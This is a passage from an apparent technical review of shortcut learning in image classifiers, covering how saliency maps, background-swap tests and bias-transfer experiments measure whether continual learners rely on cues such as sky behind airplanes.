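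For a network with average pooling, the cells of a CAM map add up to the class score apart from a constant, so the method appears complete. But the theorems pose no problem at the last layer, because the score is a linear function of that layer's activations and the effect of changing a cell can be calculated. The difficulty lies between the pixels and the last layer, where the network has many nonlinear steps. The theorems don't cover Grad-CAM++, which is not complete, but that doesn't guarantee that its maps show what the model relies on. The theorems also don't rule out tests that use more than the map, such as the network's outputs on altered images.

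### Finding a shortcut nobody expects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether people could find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. The images were knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays from which networks estimated bone age.

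They confirmed the reliance by adding the planted cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class. They compared such networks with ones for which no cue switched more than 10% of the answers. They tested plain gradients, guided backpropagation and two other gradient methods, but not Grad-CAM.

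For images with the tag, they measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights nothing but the tag. The score is SSIM, for which they treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and more than 0.75 as high:

| | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
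| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight a tag that the network relies on, but they often give almost as much weight to a tag that it ignores. With plain gradients on dog images, the score was even higher for the network that ignored the tag. The methods did much worse with background blur, which is hard to see even for someone who knows about it.

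A user who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On such images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of networks that did and did not rely on the tag, and concluded that the maps would not reveal this reliance. The scores are less decisive, because for three of the four methods they were between 0.32 and 0.42, so the maps did differ. But a user with one network has no other maps to compare, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

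They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, and a control group saw only the network's predictions. Among people not warned about shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without any explanation, so the maps lowered confidence but did not lead people to reject the classifier. Warning people in advance did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad. The only group to reject the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names.

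The debate has continued since *Post hoc Explanations*. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. It also notes that there is no generally agreed way to compare explanation methods.

Wei and colleagues worked under fairly favourable conditions, because the sky is visible, it appears in the photographs they examined, and they expected the network to use it. Unknown shortcuts are therefore a smaller problem for their argument than false alarms, where a map highlights the sky although the network hardly uses it. Yang and Kim's results suggest that Grad-CAM is less prone to false alarms than most methods, but Grad-CAM++ may be more prone to them because it ignores evidence against a class.

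### Whether the images are typical

A few chosen maps are weak evidence of how common a pattern is. If the sky were the brightest region in only 5% of a network's maps, someone who looked through 60 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Wei and colleagues' main figure therefore shows that the pattern exists but not that it is common.

Choosing which maps to display at random is an easy improvement. Draelos and Carin display maps for 72 randomly selected image-class pairs, which lets readers judge how often Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ. Counting the maps that peak on the background would be better still. With 100 random images, the margin of error for their share is at most about 10 percentage points. The count requires outlines of the objects, and drawing these by hand for 100 CIFAR-10 images would be feasible.

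### Comparing the maps of two networks

Comparing ER with OnPro requires more than maps that are faithful for typical images. Yang and Kim's experiment shows that Grad-CAM can detect a real difference between two networks, but those networks had the same design and training images, and similar accuracies of 91% and 94%. ER, by contrast, had forgotten most of what it learned. When a network has learned a class poorly, its class weights may be less selective, which makes its Grad-CAM++ map more like the plain activation map. OnPro's maps could therefore be more focused partly because it has learned the classes better, even if both networks' features respond equally to the sky. Rescaling and the coarse grid also add uncertainty.

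Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021) report both saliency maps and behaviour for the same networks in *White Paper Assistance*. They added a small black square to the corner of every apple photograph in CIFAR-100, for both training and testing. Their method trains the network to give every class the same probability on a blank white image. They compared it with ordinary training and with two existing methods against shortcuts, LfF and spectral decoupling.

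In their example maps, the other networks fixate on the square, while the network trained with white images highlights more of the picture. To check the networks' behaviour, Cheng and colleagues added the square to the test photographs of the other 99 classes. The normal accuracy on those classes is not in the paper, but it follows approximately from the overall accuracy if the networks recognise nearly all the apples, which always have the square:

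| | 99 classes without the square (%, estimated) | 99 classes with the square (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1 | 40.0 | 22 |
| White images | 66.5 | 46.9 | 20 |
| LfF | 62.7 | 42.1 | 21 |
| Spectral decoupling | 63.0 | 7.8 | 55 |

Training with white images hardly changed the drop in accuracy caused by the square, because it raised accuracy by seven points with the square and by more than four points without it. Cheng and colleagues present the seven-point gain as a large reduction in shortcut learning. With LfF, the square caused nearly the same drop as it did after training with white images, although LfF's map was still concentrated on the square. The map of the network with spectral decoupling was also concentrated there, and that network depended on the square far more than any other. The example maps therefore did not reflect how much the square affected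 the answers. Spectral decoupling also slightly improved accuracy on the ordinary test, so a network can become more accurate and more dependent on a shortcut at the same time.

Saliency maps can also change without a corresponding change in the model's behaviour. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that manipulating a network can make its saliency maps misleading. This is a reason for caution about any training method that acts directly on the maps. Elisha and colleagues, who use such a method, acknowledge that pixel-level maps are noisy and can be sensitive to image changes too small for a person to see.

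### What maps are good for

Researchers have used saliency maps to find real shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors*, a 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them.

Few people would have thought of testing for a watermark without seeing it highlighted on a map. The test was simply to add the watermark to a photograph of something else and see whether the network classifies it as a horse. Maps are a quick and easy way to find features worth testing, because each takes a fraction of a second to compute and needs no outlines or new photographs. Wei and colleagues' maps are useful in the same way, since they make it reasonable to suspect that ER uses the sky and suggest which part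 of the photograph to change.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before interpreting a real model's maps. Researchers train a similar model that has to use a known feature, then check whether the maps highlight it. For a continual learner, they could plant a coloured border in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, assign the labels at random so that only the border predicts them, and compute Grad-CAM++ maps after every task. If the maps missed the border while the network still depended on it, or highlighted it after the network had stopped using it, they would be poor evidence about whether a network relies on the sky.

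## Measuring reliance by changing the image

To test whether a network relies on the sky to recognize an airplane, researchers can replace the sky, leave the airplane unchanged, and see whether the prediction changes. The share of photographs whose prediction changes is a measure of reliance. The test requires no gradients, target layer or colour scale, so it works for both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Editing the image is the difficult part, because researchers have to choose a replacement for the sky and then separate the effect of losing the sky from the effect of a badly cut-out airplane.

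### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, eight of which make up the four tasks in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program, removed the worst cut-outs from the test set by hand, and produced several versions of every test photograph. The resulting dataset is ImageNet-9. Its most useful versions are these:

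| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Only-BG-T | Hidden under a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a photograph of the next class in a fixed order |

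The background gap is the difference in accuracy between two of them:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \text{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand})$$

Both versions contain cut-out objects with rough edges, so the damage from cutting and pasting should roughly cancel out. Two ResNet-50 networks show why this matters, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

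| Accuracy (%) | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Both networks lose about 20 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, but the ImageNet network's background gap is less than half the other network's, which suggests that it relies less on the background. It loses 13.9 of those points on Mixed-Same, where the background still suits the object. The other network also does much better when shown only the background. The gap may still understate reliance, because Mixed-Same removes everything specific to the original scene, such as the branch under a bird.

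Every network Xiao and colleagues tested had a gap, of 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. They could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and a sixteenfold increase in training data hardly changed it. The small effect of extra data is some evidence against Kim and colleagues' argument that scarce data amplifies shortcuts, although these networks went through their data 200 times rather than once.

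Three other figures from *Noise or Signal* are striking but need care:

- Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing gives 11%. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but this doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses.
- An ordinary network needed the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that it was right on Original and wrong on Mixed-Rand. This count has no Mixed-Same control, so it includes objects that the network lost because of the cutting.
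- For 87.5% of objects, at least one background changed the answer to the background's own class. This is a worst case over a large collection of backgrounds. One insect background fooled a network on 52% of the objects that were not insects.

Those figures describe networks from 2020 and earlier. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps of 4.7 points for a larger ResNet with modern training, and 6.0 and 5.3 for two sizes of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. These are close to the 6.0 of the older ResNet-50, so better pretraining has not removed the gap. The paper's own model has a gap of 2.4 points. Its first stage selects the patches that belong to the object, and its second stage classifies the image from those patches alone.

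*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three encoders pretrained on images with captions. Its new encoder had the smallest accuracy drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, 17.2 points, compared with 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. Subtracting the drops on Mixed-Same gives background gaps of 11.3, 11.1 and 12.1 points, respectively. By that measure the new encoder has no advantage over SigLIP, and its smaller total drop comes from handling pasted images better.

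### Airplanes away from the sky

Whether sky matters for airplanes in particular is a question that Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, comes close to answering. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs from COCO, a dataset with outlines of everyday objects, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The baseline was the same object on flat grey. For 20 ImageNet classifiers, the average change in accuracy on airplanes was:

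| Background | Change from grey (points) |
|---|---|
| Clouds | −4.2 |
| Sky | −5.5 |
| Concrete wall | −26.9 |
| Snow | −30.2 |
| Sea | −36.5 |
| Tree | −39.4 |
| Grass | −44.1 |
| Building | −51.3 |

This is strong evidence that ordinary classifiers recognise airplanes much less reliably when the sky is missing. But airplanes are the extreme case, so they are a poor guide to how common background cues are across classes. Cats were the next most sensitive class, and no background lowered accuracy on them by more than 24 points. For dogs, the effects ranged from −2.1 to +0.4 points.

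The result also depends on what replaces the sky. The sky would seem to matter a great deal if a building replaced it, but hardly at all if grey did. These classifiers recognised airplanes slightly less accurately on sky than on grey, so they don't need a blue sky. They may fail on grass because grass is evidence for other classes, or they may succeed on grey because it resembles an overcast sky.

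### Counting changed answers

None of the classifiers in these tests learned its classes in sequence. For continual learners, Lee and colleagues proposed the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR), which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after someone flips the suspected cue. With $h(x_i)$ as the model's answer for image $x_i$, $y_i$ as the correct label and $x_i^*$ as the edited image,

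$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\#\{i : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } h(x_i^*) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : h(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

In a version of CIFAR-100 where colour partly predicts the class, the flip turns a colour image grey or restores the colour of a grey one. It adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 colour photographs correctly. When the photographs are converted to grey, it gets 20 of those 80 wrong but 5 of the other 20 right. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 65%, because the 5 new correct answers offset some of the 20 lost ones. The BMR is 20/80, or 25%, because it counts every lost answer and ignores the gains.

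BMR has two weaknesses in continual learning. It leaves out images that the model already gets wrong, which after several tasks may be most of the images from the first task. A score above zero also doesn't necessarily show reliance on a shortcut, because a model with unreliable knowledge will change some answers after almost any edit.

A second model, trained without the shortcut, can help provide the missing baseline. In a test described in *Stable but Wrong* (2026), researchers added a small patch to 9,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and counted every changed answer, right or wrong. The patch changed 33.5% of the answers from a network that had learned to rely on it in training, and 1.2% of the answers from a matching network with clean training. Nearly all of the 33.5% therefore reflects what the first network learned, since the patch itself does little damage.

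For some cues there is no simple edit. Lee and colleagues also studied photographs of faces, where a model had to tell whether a person was young and the suspected cue was gender. They considered it too difficult to turn a photograph of a woman into one of the same person as a man, so they used the difference of class-wise accuracy (DCA) as a stand-in. For each class, DCA takes the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups of people, then averages over the classes:

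$$\text{DCA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\max_{a,a'}\big|\text{Acc}_{y,a} - \text{Acc}_{y,a'}\big|$$

Here $\text{Acc}_{y,a}$ is the accuracy on images of class $y$ from group $a$. With invented numbers:

| Accuracy (%) | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Not young | 60 | 85 | 25 |

The DCA is (20 + 25) / 2 = 22.5 points. This pattern would fit a model that treats women as young and men as old, but the two groups consist of different people in different photographs. If the photographs of young men were darker, the model could do worse on them without using gender. DCA is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than BMR. Lee and colleagues used both to study whether a bias learned in one task affects answers on another.

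Another approach tests the object and the cue separately. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothes on CIFAR-10 photographs and made a patch, the background or a colour cast predict the type of clothing. They then subtracted a network's accuracy on images with only the cue from its accuracy on images with only the object, so a positive result means the network does better with the object. Kim and colleagues' test of DropTop on images without backgrounds measures accuracy with the object alone, but not with the cue alone.

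### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to stick with a familiar method when a better one is available. Kai Gu and Weishi Shi suggest in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* that continual learners may have a similar problem if, as Lesort warned, they protect old shortcuts along with old knowledge. Their Einstellung Rigidity Index (ERI) consists of three numbers intended to detect this.

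A ResNet-18 was trained in two phases on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 superclasses. The first phase used eight superclasses, with no cue added to the images. The second used four new superclasses, and every training image in two of them had a 4-by-4-pixel magenta square in the top left corner. The baseline was a network trained from scratch on only the second phase. At test time, accuracy on the two superclasses with the square was measured first with the magenta square visible, then with a black square painted over it.

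Let $E(\tau)$ be the number of passes through the second phase's data that a network needs to reach accuracy $\tau$ on the patched images. Replayed images don't count towards it. The first measure, adaptation delay, compares the continual learner (CL) with the network trained from scratch (S):

$$AD = E_{CL}(\tau) - E_S(\tau)$$

A negative value means that the continual learner got there sooner. Performance deficit compares their final accuracies on the patched images:

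$$PD = A_S - A_{CL}$$

A positive value means that the continual learner ended up worse. The last measure starts from the effect of the patch on each network, $\Delta = A^{patch} - A^{mask}$, which is positive if the patch helps. Relative suboptimal feature reliance is the difference between these effects:

$$SFR_{rel} = \Delta_{CL} - \Delta_S$$

Gu and Shi treat a strongly negative delay, a deficit of zero or less, and a positive relative reliance together as the warning sign. The continual learner would then be faster and at least as accurate, but would depend more on the patch.

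They tested plain fine-tuning, an online version of EWC, DER++, gradient projection memory (GPM), which blocks weight changes in directions that matter for old tasks, and deep generative replay (DGR), which replays images from a generative model instead of stored ones. The average accuracies and the resulting measures were:

| | Magenta patch | Black square | Superclasses without a patch | $PD$ | $SFR_{rel}$ |
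|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.628 | 0.608 | 0.706 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.793 | 0.028 | −0.115 |
| EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | 0.804 | 0.022 | −0.105 |
| DER++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.796 | 0.027 | −0.095 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.026 | −0.112 |
| DGR | 0.381 | 0.502 | 0.730 | 0.247 | −0.141 |

The effect of the patch is 0.601 − 0.676 = −0.075 for DER++ and 0.628 − 0.608 = +0.020 for the network trained from scratch. The relative reliance of DER++ is −0.075 − 0.020 = −0.095. The patch hurt DER++ and the other four methods, and none of them exploited it as a shortcut.

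The continual learners may still have responded to the patch. Gu and Shi also define a version that compares the absolute sizes of the two effects, which gives 0.075 − 0.020 = 0.055 for DER++. If reliance means how much the answers change when the cue changes, DER++ probably relied on the patch more than the baseline did. Counting changed answers image by image would show whether it did.

The paper's text contradicts its table in several places. One passage in the results gives the continual learners an average deficit of −0.11 and concludes that they outperform the baseline, but every deficit in the table is positive. Another passage describes their relative reliance as slightly positive. A figure caption states that the patch hurts all networks, but in the table it slightly helps the network trained from scratch. The abstract describes the findings as consistent with rigidity, while the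 discussion concludes that they do not indicate it. The table is more reliable than the text because its last two columns can be calculated exactly from its accuracies.

The experiment has more serious problems than the signs. Both patched superclasses carry the same patch, so a network that used only the patch could at best guess between the two and get 50% right. The main threshold for adaptation delay is 60%, so every network that reached it must have used something else as well. Four of the continual learners finished with accuracies between 60.0% and 60.6%, so whether and when they crossed the threshold may have depended largely on chance. Gu and Shi report that the delay varied with the threshold but give no table of delays.

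It's also unclear whether the patch was a shortcut for any of the networks. It raised the baseline's accuracy by 0.020, but the masked accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 over four training runs, so this gain could easily be noise. The first phase contained no patch, so the continual learners had no old shortcut. The experiment can therefore show how earlier training affects the response to a new cue, but not whether an old shortcut keeps a network from learning a better solution.

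Finally, the black square has the same shape and position as the magenta one, so a network that had learned to detect a square in the corner might respond to both, and the test would miss its reliance on the square. The black square could also disturb the networks in its own way. Gu and Shi made the patched images from ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, so they could have used the originals as the comparison.

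### Separating the cue from the edit

A network may change its answer because an edited image looks strange, whether the edit is a cut-out, a black square or a swapped sky. Researchers can estimate this effect with an edit that leaves the cue in place. Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Two of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the first set of photographs and six failed on the second, so even careful pasting can affect the result.

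Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, used a similar control for photographs of ships. They replaced a part of one ship, such as the hull, with the same part of a ship of a different type. As a control, they took the part from another ship of the same type. In simplified form, their corrected measure is

$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{part from another class}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{part from the same class})$$

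The subtraction assumes that visible seams do equal damage in both cases. To check the method, the researchers planted shortcuts of known strength in the hull and compared the uncorrected flip rate with accuracy on the images where the shortcut was misleading. Across 45 combinations of shortcut, training method and random seed, the correlation was −0.94. Flip rates can therefore rank networks correctly by their reliance on a planted cue, at least when the swaps are well made.

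Measured reliance can also depend on how the image changes from start to finish. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compared 72 models on pairs of ImageNet-9 images that had the same object but different backgrounds. Each pair started as the same blurred image and became clear either all at once or region by region. Going region by region raised the models' total response by nearly 80%, but barely changed the part that agreed with their response to the finished images. Most of the increase came from responses to partly revealed images, so adding up responses over many partial edits can greatly exaggerate reliance.

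Using real photographs avoids cutting and pasting. Li mentions CounterAnimal, a benchmark that compares animals in common and uncommon surroundings. But a photograph of an airplane on grass may also show it from an unusual angle or partly hidden, so more than the background changes.

An edit can also miss a cue that the network uses. For example, a network might recognise an airplane if it detects either a wing or the sky. Replacing only the sky or covering only the wing would not change its answer, so neither cue would seem to matter, but removing both would change it. Mohammad and Younis discuss such interactions in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), noting that adding up the effects of several cues assumes that the cues do not interact, although in practice they do. In a continual learner, the sky could become important later if training on new tasks damages the wing features.

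### From a bright region to a test

An edit can only test a cue that someone already suspects, and saliency maps help find such cues. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* shows why the map should then be checked with an edit. In two vision transformers, background patches predicted the correct class in about 90% of cases, so a map would suggest that the background contains much of the evidence. When the researchers covered the object, this figure fell steeply, because attention had spread evidence from the object to the background patches.

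Even when a saliency map falls on the object, the model's reliance on the object still needs to be tested. Dembinsky and colleagues used training methods that act directly on saliency maps to increase the share of the map on the object by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points.

A good test also uses different photographs from those that suggested the cue. Li searched 40,320 ways of assigning the eight backgrounds to the eight objects for the one that most reduced accuracy in half of the classifiers. On the same photographs, that assignment lowered the other half's accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random assignments. After allowing for the search, the lower bound on this effect was only 1.3 points, because the worst of so many assignments will look bad partly by chance. The result on new photographs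 was much more convincing, with a drop of 6.6 points and a lower bound of 4.2. Looking through saliency maps for bright backgrounds is also a search, so some of the cues it turns up are likely to be due to chance.

For a network trained on Split CIFAR-10, researchers could compute CAM maps for a random sample of test airplanes and note which parts of the background are bright. If it is mostly the sky, they could draw outlines around airplanes in a second sample and change what lies behind them. An invented result for 100 airplanes that the network originally classified correctly might look like this:

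| Background | Still classified as an airplane |
|---|---|
| Its own, after cutting out the airplane and pasting it back | 96 |
| The sky from another airplane photograph | 92 |
| Grass | 60 |

The BMR for the change to grass is 40%. But the network also misclassifies eight airplanes when their background is replaced with a different sky, and cutting and pasting alone accounts for four of those errors. Subtracting all eight leaves 32 percentage points for the change from sky to grass. For cues found with saliency maps, Gu and Shi recommend further controls, such as masking a random region of the same size, using several mask colours, and applying the same mask to classes where no shortcut is suspected.

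The researchers could repeat the test on the same photographs after each later task. They should also include airplanes that the network has started to classify as birds, which BMR leaves out. If the sky causes these errors, replacing it with a neutral background should change some of those predictions back to "airplane".

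## Whether shortcuts cause forgetting and pass between tasks

Replacing the sky behind an airplane shows whether a network relies on the sky, but not whether this reliance makes it forget airplanes. The network could rely on the sky in every task and forget airplanes for another reason. Wei and colleagues support the claim that shortcuts cause forgetting mainly with saliency maps. Kim and colleagues also offer an argument and two experiments.

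### Slower learning and faster forgetting

The argument has two parts. The first is that a shortcut from one task slows down learning of the next. If a feature responds to sky, and the next task's images also show sky, the feature is active on both old and new classes and cannot be used to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn new features from a poor starting point, and does so more slowly than a network without the shortcut.

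The other part is about forgetting. If a network learns to recognise birds by the sky, its sky feature raises the bird score more than any other. It also does this on old airplane photographs, which makes the network more likely to label them as birds. Kim and colleagues expect the effect to be large because, on average, shortcut features $s$ are more active than non-shortcut features $n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\big[|f_s(x)|\big] > \mathbb{E}_{n\in\mathcal{N}}\big[|f_n(x)|\big]$$

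Both proofs assume that the two tasks share the cue. Airplanes and birds meet this condition, while airplanes and frogs mostly don't.

A cue shared between tasks need not slow learning. In the second task of Split CIFAR-10, the network learns to tell birds from cats. Sky separates birds from cats, though not from airplanes, so a network that already detects sky might learn this task faster. It would then forget airplanes because the old feature was so useful for the new task. Slower learning is more likely if both new classes appear against the sky.

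A very active shortcut feature does not necessarily cause forgetting, because other features also affect the score. In the earlier example, an old airplane photograph scored 0.8 for airplane and 1.2 for bird. If a wing feature added 0.6 to the airplane score, the total would be 1.4, and the model would classify the photograph correctly despite the sky. An active feature also contributes little if its weights are small. Because the inequality compares averages per feature, many weak object features can together outweigh a few strong shortcuts. Kim and colleagues support the inequality by citing research from outside continual learning.

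In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on artificial data with replay and tracked how strongly it represented each known feature. Features faded most when they were weak and overlapped heavily with others, while strong features mostly lasted despite overlap. If shortcuts are the strongest features, later training might preserve the sky feature and erode the wing feature, making the network depend on the sky even more than before.

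### Coloured digits and isolated backgrounds

Kim and colleagues first tested their argument on handwritten digits. A network trained with ER learned to distinguish 0 from 1, then 2 from 3. When the colour of each digit revealed its label, the network learned the second pair more slowly and forgot the first pair faster than it did with ordinary digits.

Their description of the colours is inconsistent, however. They say that the network learns the second pair slowly because red and green, the colours of 0 and 1, are of no use for 2 and 3, but that it forgets the first pair because red or green becomes a cue for 2 or 3. If the second pair had new colours, the tasks shared no cue and the argument does not explain the forgetting. If it had the same colours, a network that relied on colour would confuse 0 with 2 even if it trained on all four digits together.

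The second experiment used ImageNet-9. One network saw only backgrounds and another saw only objects, and both used ER:

| | Backgrounds only | Objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task 1 (%) | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| Accuracy after task 2 (%) | 35.4 | 37.3 |
| Accuracy after task 3 (%) | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Accuracy after task 4 (%) | 16.3 | 21.2 |
| Average forgetting (points) | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Accuracy with standard training, without a sequence (%) | 28.4 | 29.1 |

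The networks start level, and the gap grows to 4.9 points by the end, compared with 0.7 points in standard training. This is some evidence that learning in sequence harms background features more. But always giving the same answer would score 50% on the first task, so neither network had learned much about it. The experiment also compares two kinds of picture, so it doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs forgets more if it relies on their backgrounds.

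### Airplanes and automobiles

Wei and colleagues observed that after ER learned birds and cats, its accuracy had fallen more on airplanes than on automobiles. They write that this is "probably" because birds have backgrounds more like those of airplanes.

The observation fits their account, but birds also share wings and an outline with airplanes. Researchers could first check whether ER labels the airplanes it forgets as birds much more often than as cats. To separate the effect of the sky from that of the shape, they could repeat the second task with the same birds pasted onto grass. If the sky is responsible, ER should then forget fewer airplanes.

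Wei and colleagues do publish a breakdown of errors for OCM and OnPro after the fifth task, which introduces ships and trucks. These are OCM's predictions for three of the older classes:

| Correct class | Predicted correctly (%) | Predicted ship (%) | Predicted truck (%) | Predicted bird (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 37.6 | 36.5 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Automobile | 56.8 | 10.9 | 29.9 | 0.1 |
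| Deer | 61.7 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

By this point, few of the errors on airplanes involve birds. OCM assigns 49% of airplanes but only 13% of deer to the two newest classes, so a general preference for new classes doesn't fully explain the errors. Similarity between classes also matters, though the table doesn't show whether the similarity is in the objects or the backgrounds. Ships and airplanes both tend to appear against blue backgrounds, but both are also large machines with smooth hulls. Trucks and automobiles both appear on roads, and both have wheels and windscreens.

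OnPro's results don't fit the background account especially well. Its accuracy is 25.4 percentage points higher than OCM's on airplanes and 30.2 points higher on automobiles. If its advantage came mainly from ignoring the sky, one would expect a larger gain on airplanes than on automobiles. OnPro also labels more airplanes as birds than OCM does (6.2% compared with 2.8%), perhaps partly because it labels far fewer as ships.

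### Bias transfer between tasks

A shortcut from one task can also affect the model's answers on other tasks, even if their own training images give no reason to use it. Lee and colleagues studied this bias transfer with three kinds of cue:

| Dataset | Cue | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Whether the image is in colour or grey | Ten tasks of ten classes, with the task given at test time |
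| CelebA | Gender, when judging whether a face is young | The same two classes in every task, with different groups of faces |
| Split ImageNet-100 | A watermark, common in photographs of cartons | Ten tasks of ten classes, without the task given at test time |

Lee and colleagues used seven bias levels for colour and gender. At level 0, half the training images of each class are in colour and half are grey. At level 6, 99% of the images in some classes are in colour, and 99% of the images in the other classes are grey. The watermark has only two levels, depending on whether a task includes the carton class.

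They ran each method with many settings, such as different penalty strengths for EWC and buffer sizes for ER. They then subtracted each run's intransigence from its forgetting to see whether the run favoured stability (a low result) or plasticity (a high one). Intransigence is how far a run's accuracy on new tasks falls below that of plain fine-tuning.

In the forward test, the model learned a first task at level 0 or 6, then an unbiased second task. After a biased first task, it usually relied more on the cue in the second, as measured by BMR for colour and watermarks and by DCA for gender. The more a method favoured stability, the larger this effect was. This fits Lesort's warning that methods such as EWC also protect shortcuts.

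The backward test reversed the bias levels. A biased second task made the model rely more on the cue in the first task, especially when the method favoured plasticity. Freezing the network after the first task minimized this effect. Favouring stability over plasticity therefore doesn't remove the problem, because it still lets bias pass from earlier tasks to later ones.

Colour bias also lasted. In a sequence of ten tasks where only the first was biased, the model still relied more on colour in the tenth. In a five-task experiment, the model's reliance on colour in the unbiased last task increased with the number of biased earlier tasks. Biases from different cues can also accumulate. When one CelebA task linked youth to gender and the next linked youth to smiling, both biases affected a third, unbiased task.

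One of the two exceptions was plain fine-tuning on CelebA, where a biased first task made no difference to the second. Lee and colleagues suggest that how easily a network forgets a bias depends on the type of bias.

The other exception was backward transfer on Split ImageNet-100. Adding a watermark changed 29.4% of the correct answers on the first task, whether or not the second task included cartons. Lee and colleagues found some transfer that this total does not show. With cartons, 5.7% of the answers changed to "carton" and 21.6% to the other nine new classes, an average of 2.4% each. Without cartons, 28.1% changed to the ten new classes, an average of 2.8% each. The network had therefore linked watermarks to cartons, but it was so biased towards new classes that almost any disturbance changed its answers to one of them.

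These experiments are strong evidence that continual learners pass shortcuts between tasks, but weak evidence on whether shortcuts cause forgetting. In the ten-task sequences, accuracy on the affected task was about the same whether or not another task was biased. A biased tenth task changed what the model relied on in the first task without noticeably lowering its accuracy there. However, Lee and colleagues compared runs with a similar balance of stability and plasticity, which would make a difference in forgetting hard to see. They also told the model which task each image came from, so it could not mistake an old class for a new class with the same cue. That mistake is how shortcuts are supposed to cause forgetting in the example of airplanes and birds.

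### When fine-tuning removes a bias

Bias also transfers when someone adapts a pretrained network to a single new task. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, trained a network on the dataset, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images then caused more misclassifications in this network than in one pretrained without squares. The effect was smaller when fine-tuning changed the whole network instead of only the last layer.

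They explain this with a linear classifier that has weights $w$. For an image $x$ with label $y$ (0 or 1), the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_w \ell = \big(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\big)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training image. If a pattern $v$ is orthogonal to all the new images, meaning that $v^\top x = 0$ for each of them, no update can change its effect on the score, $w^\top v$. The network keeps the bias because nothing in the new data bears on it.

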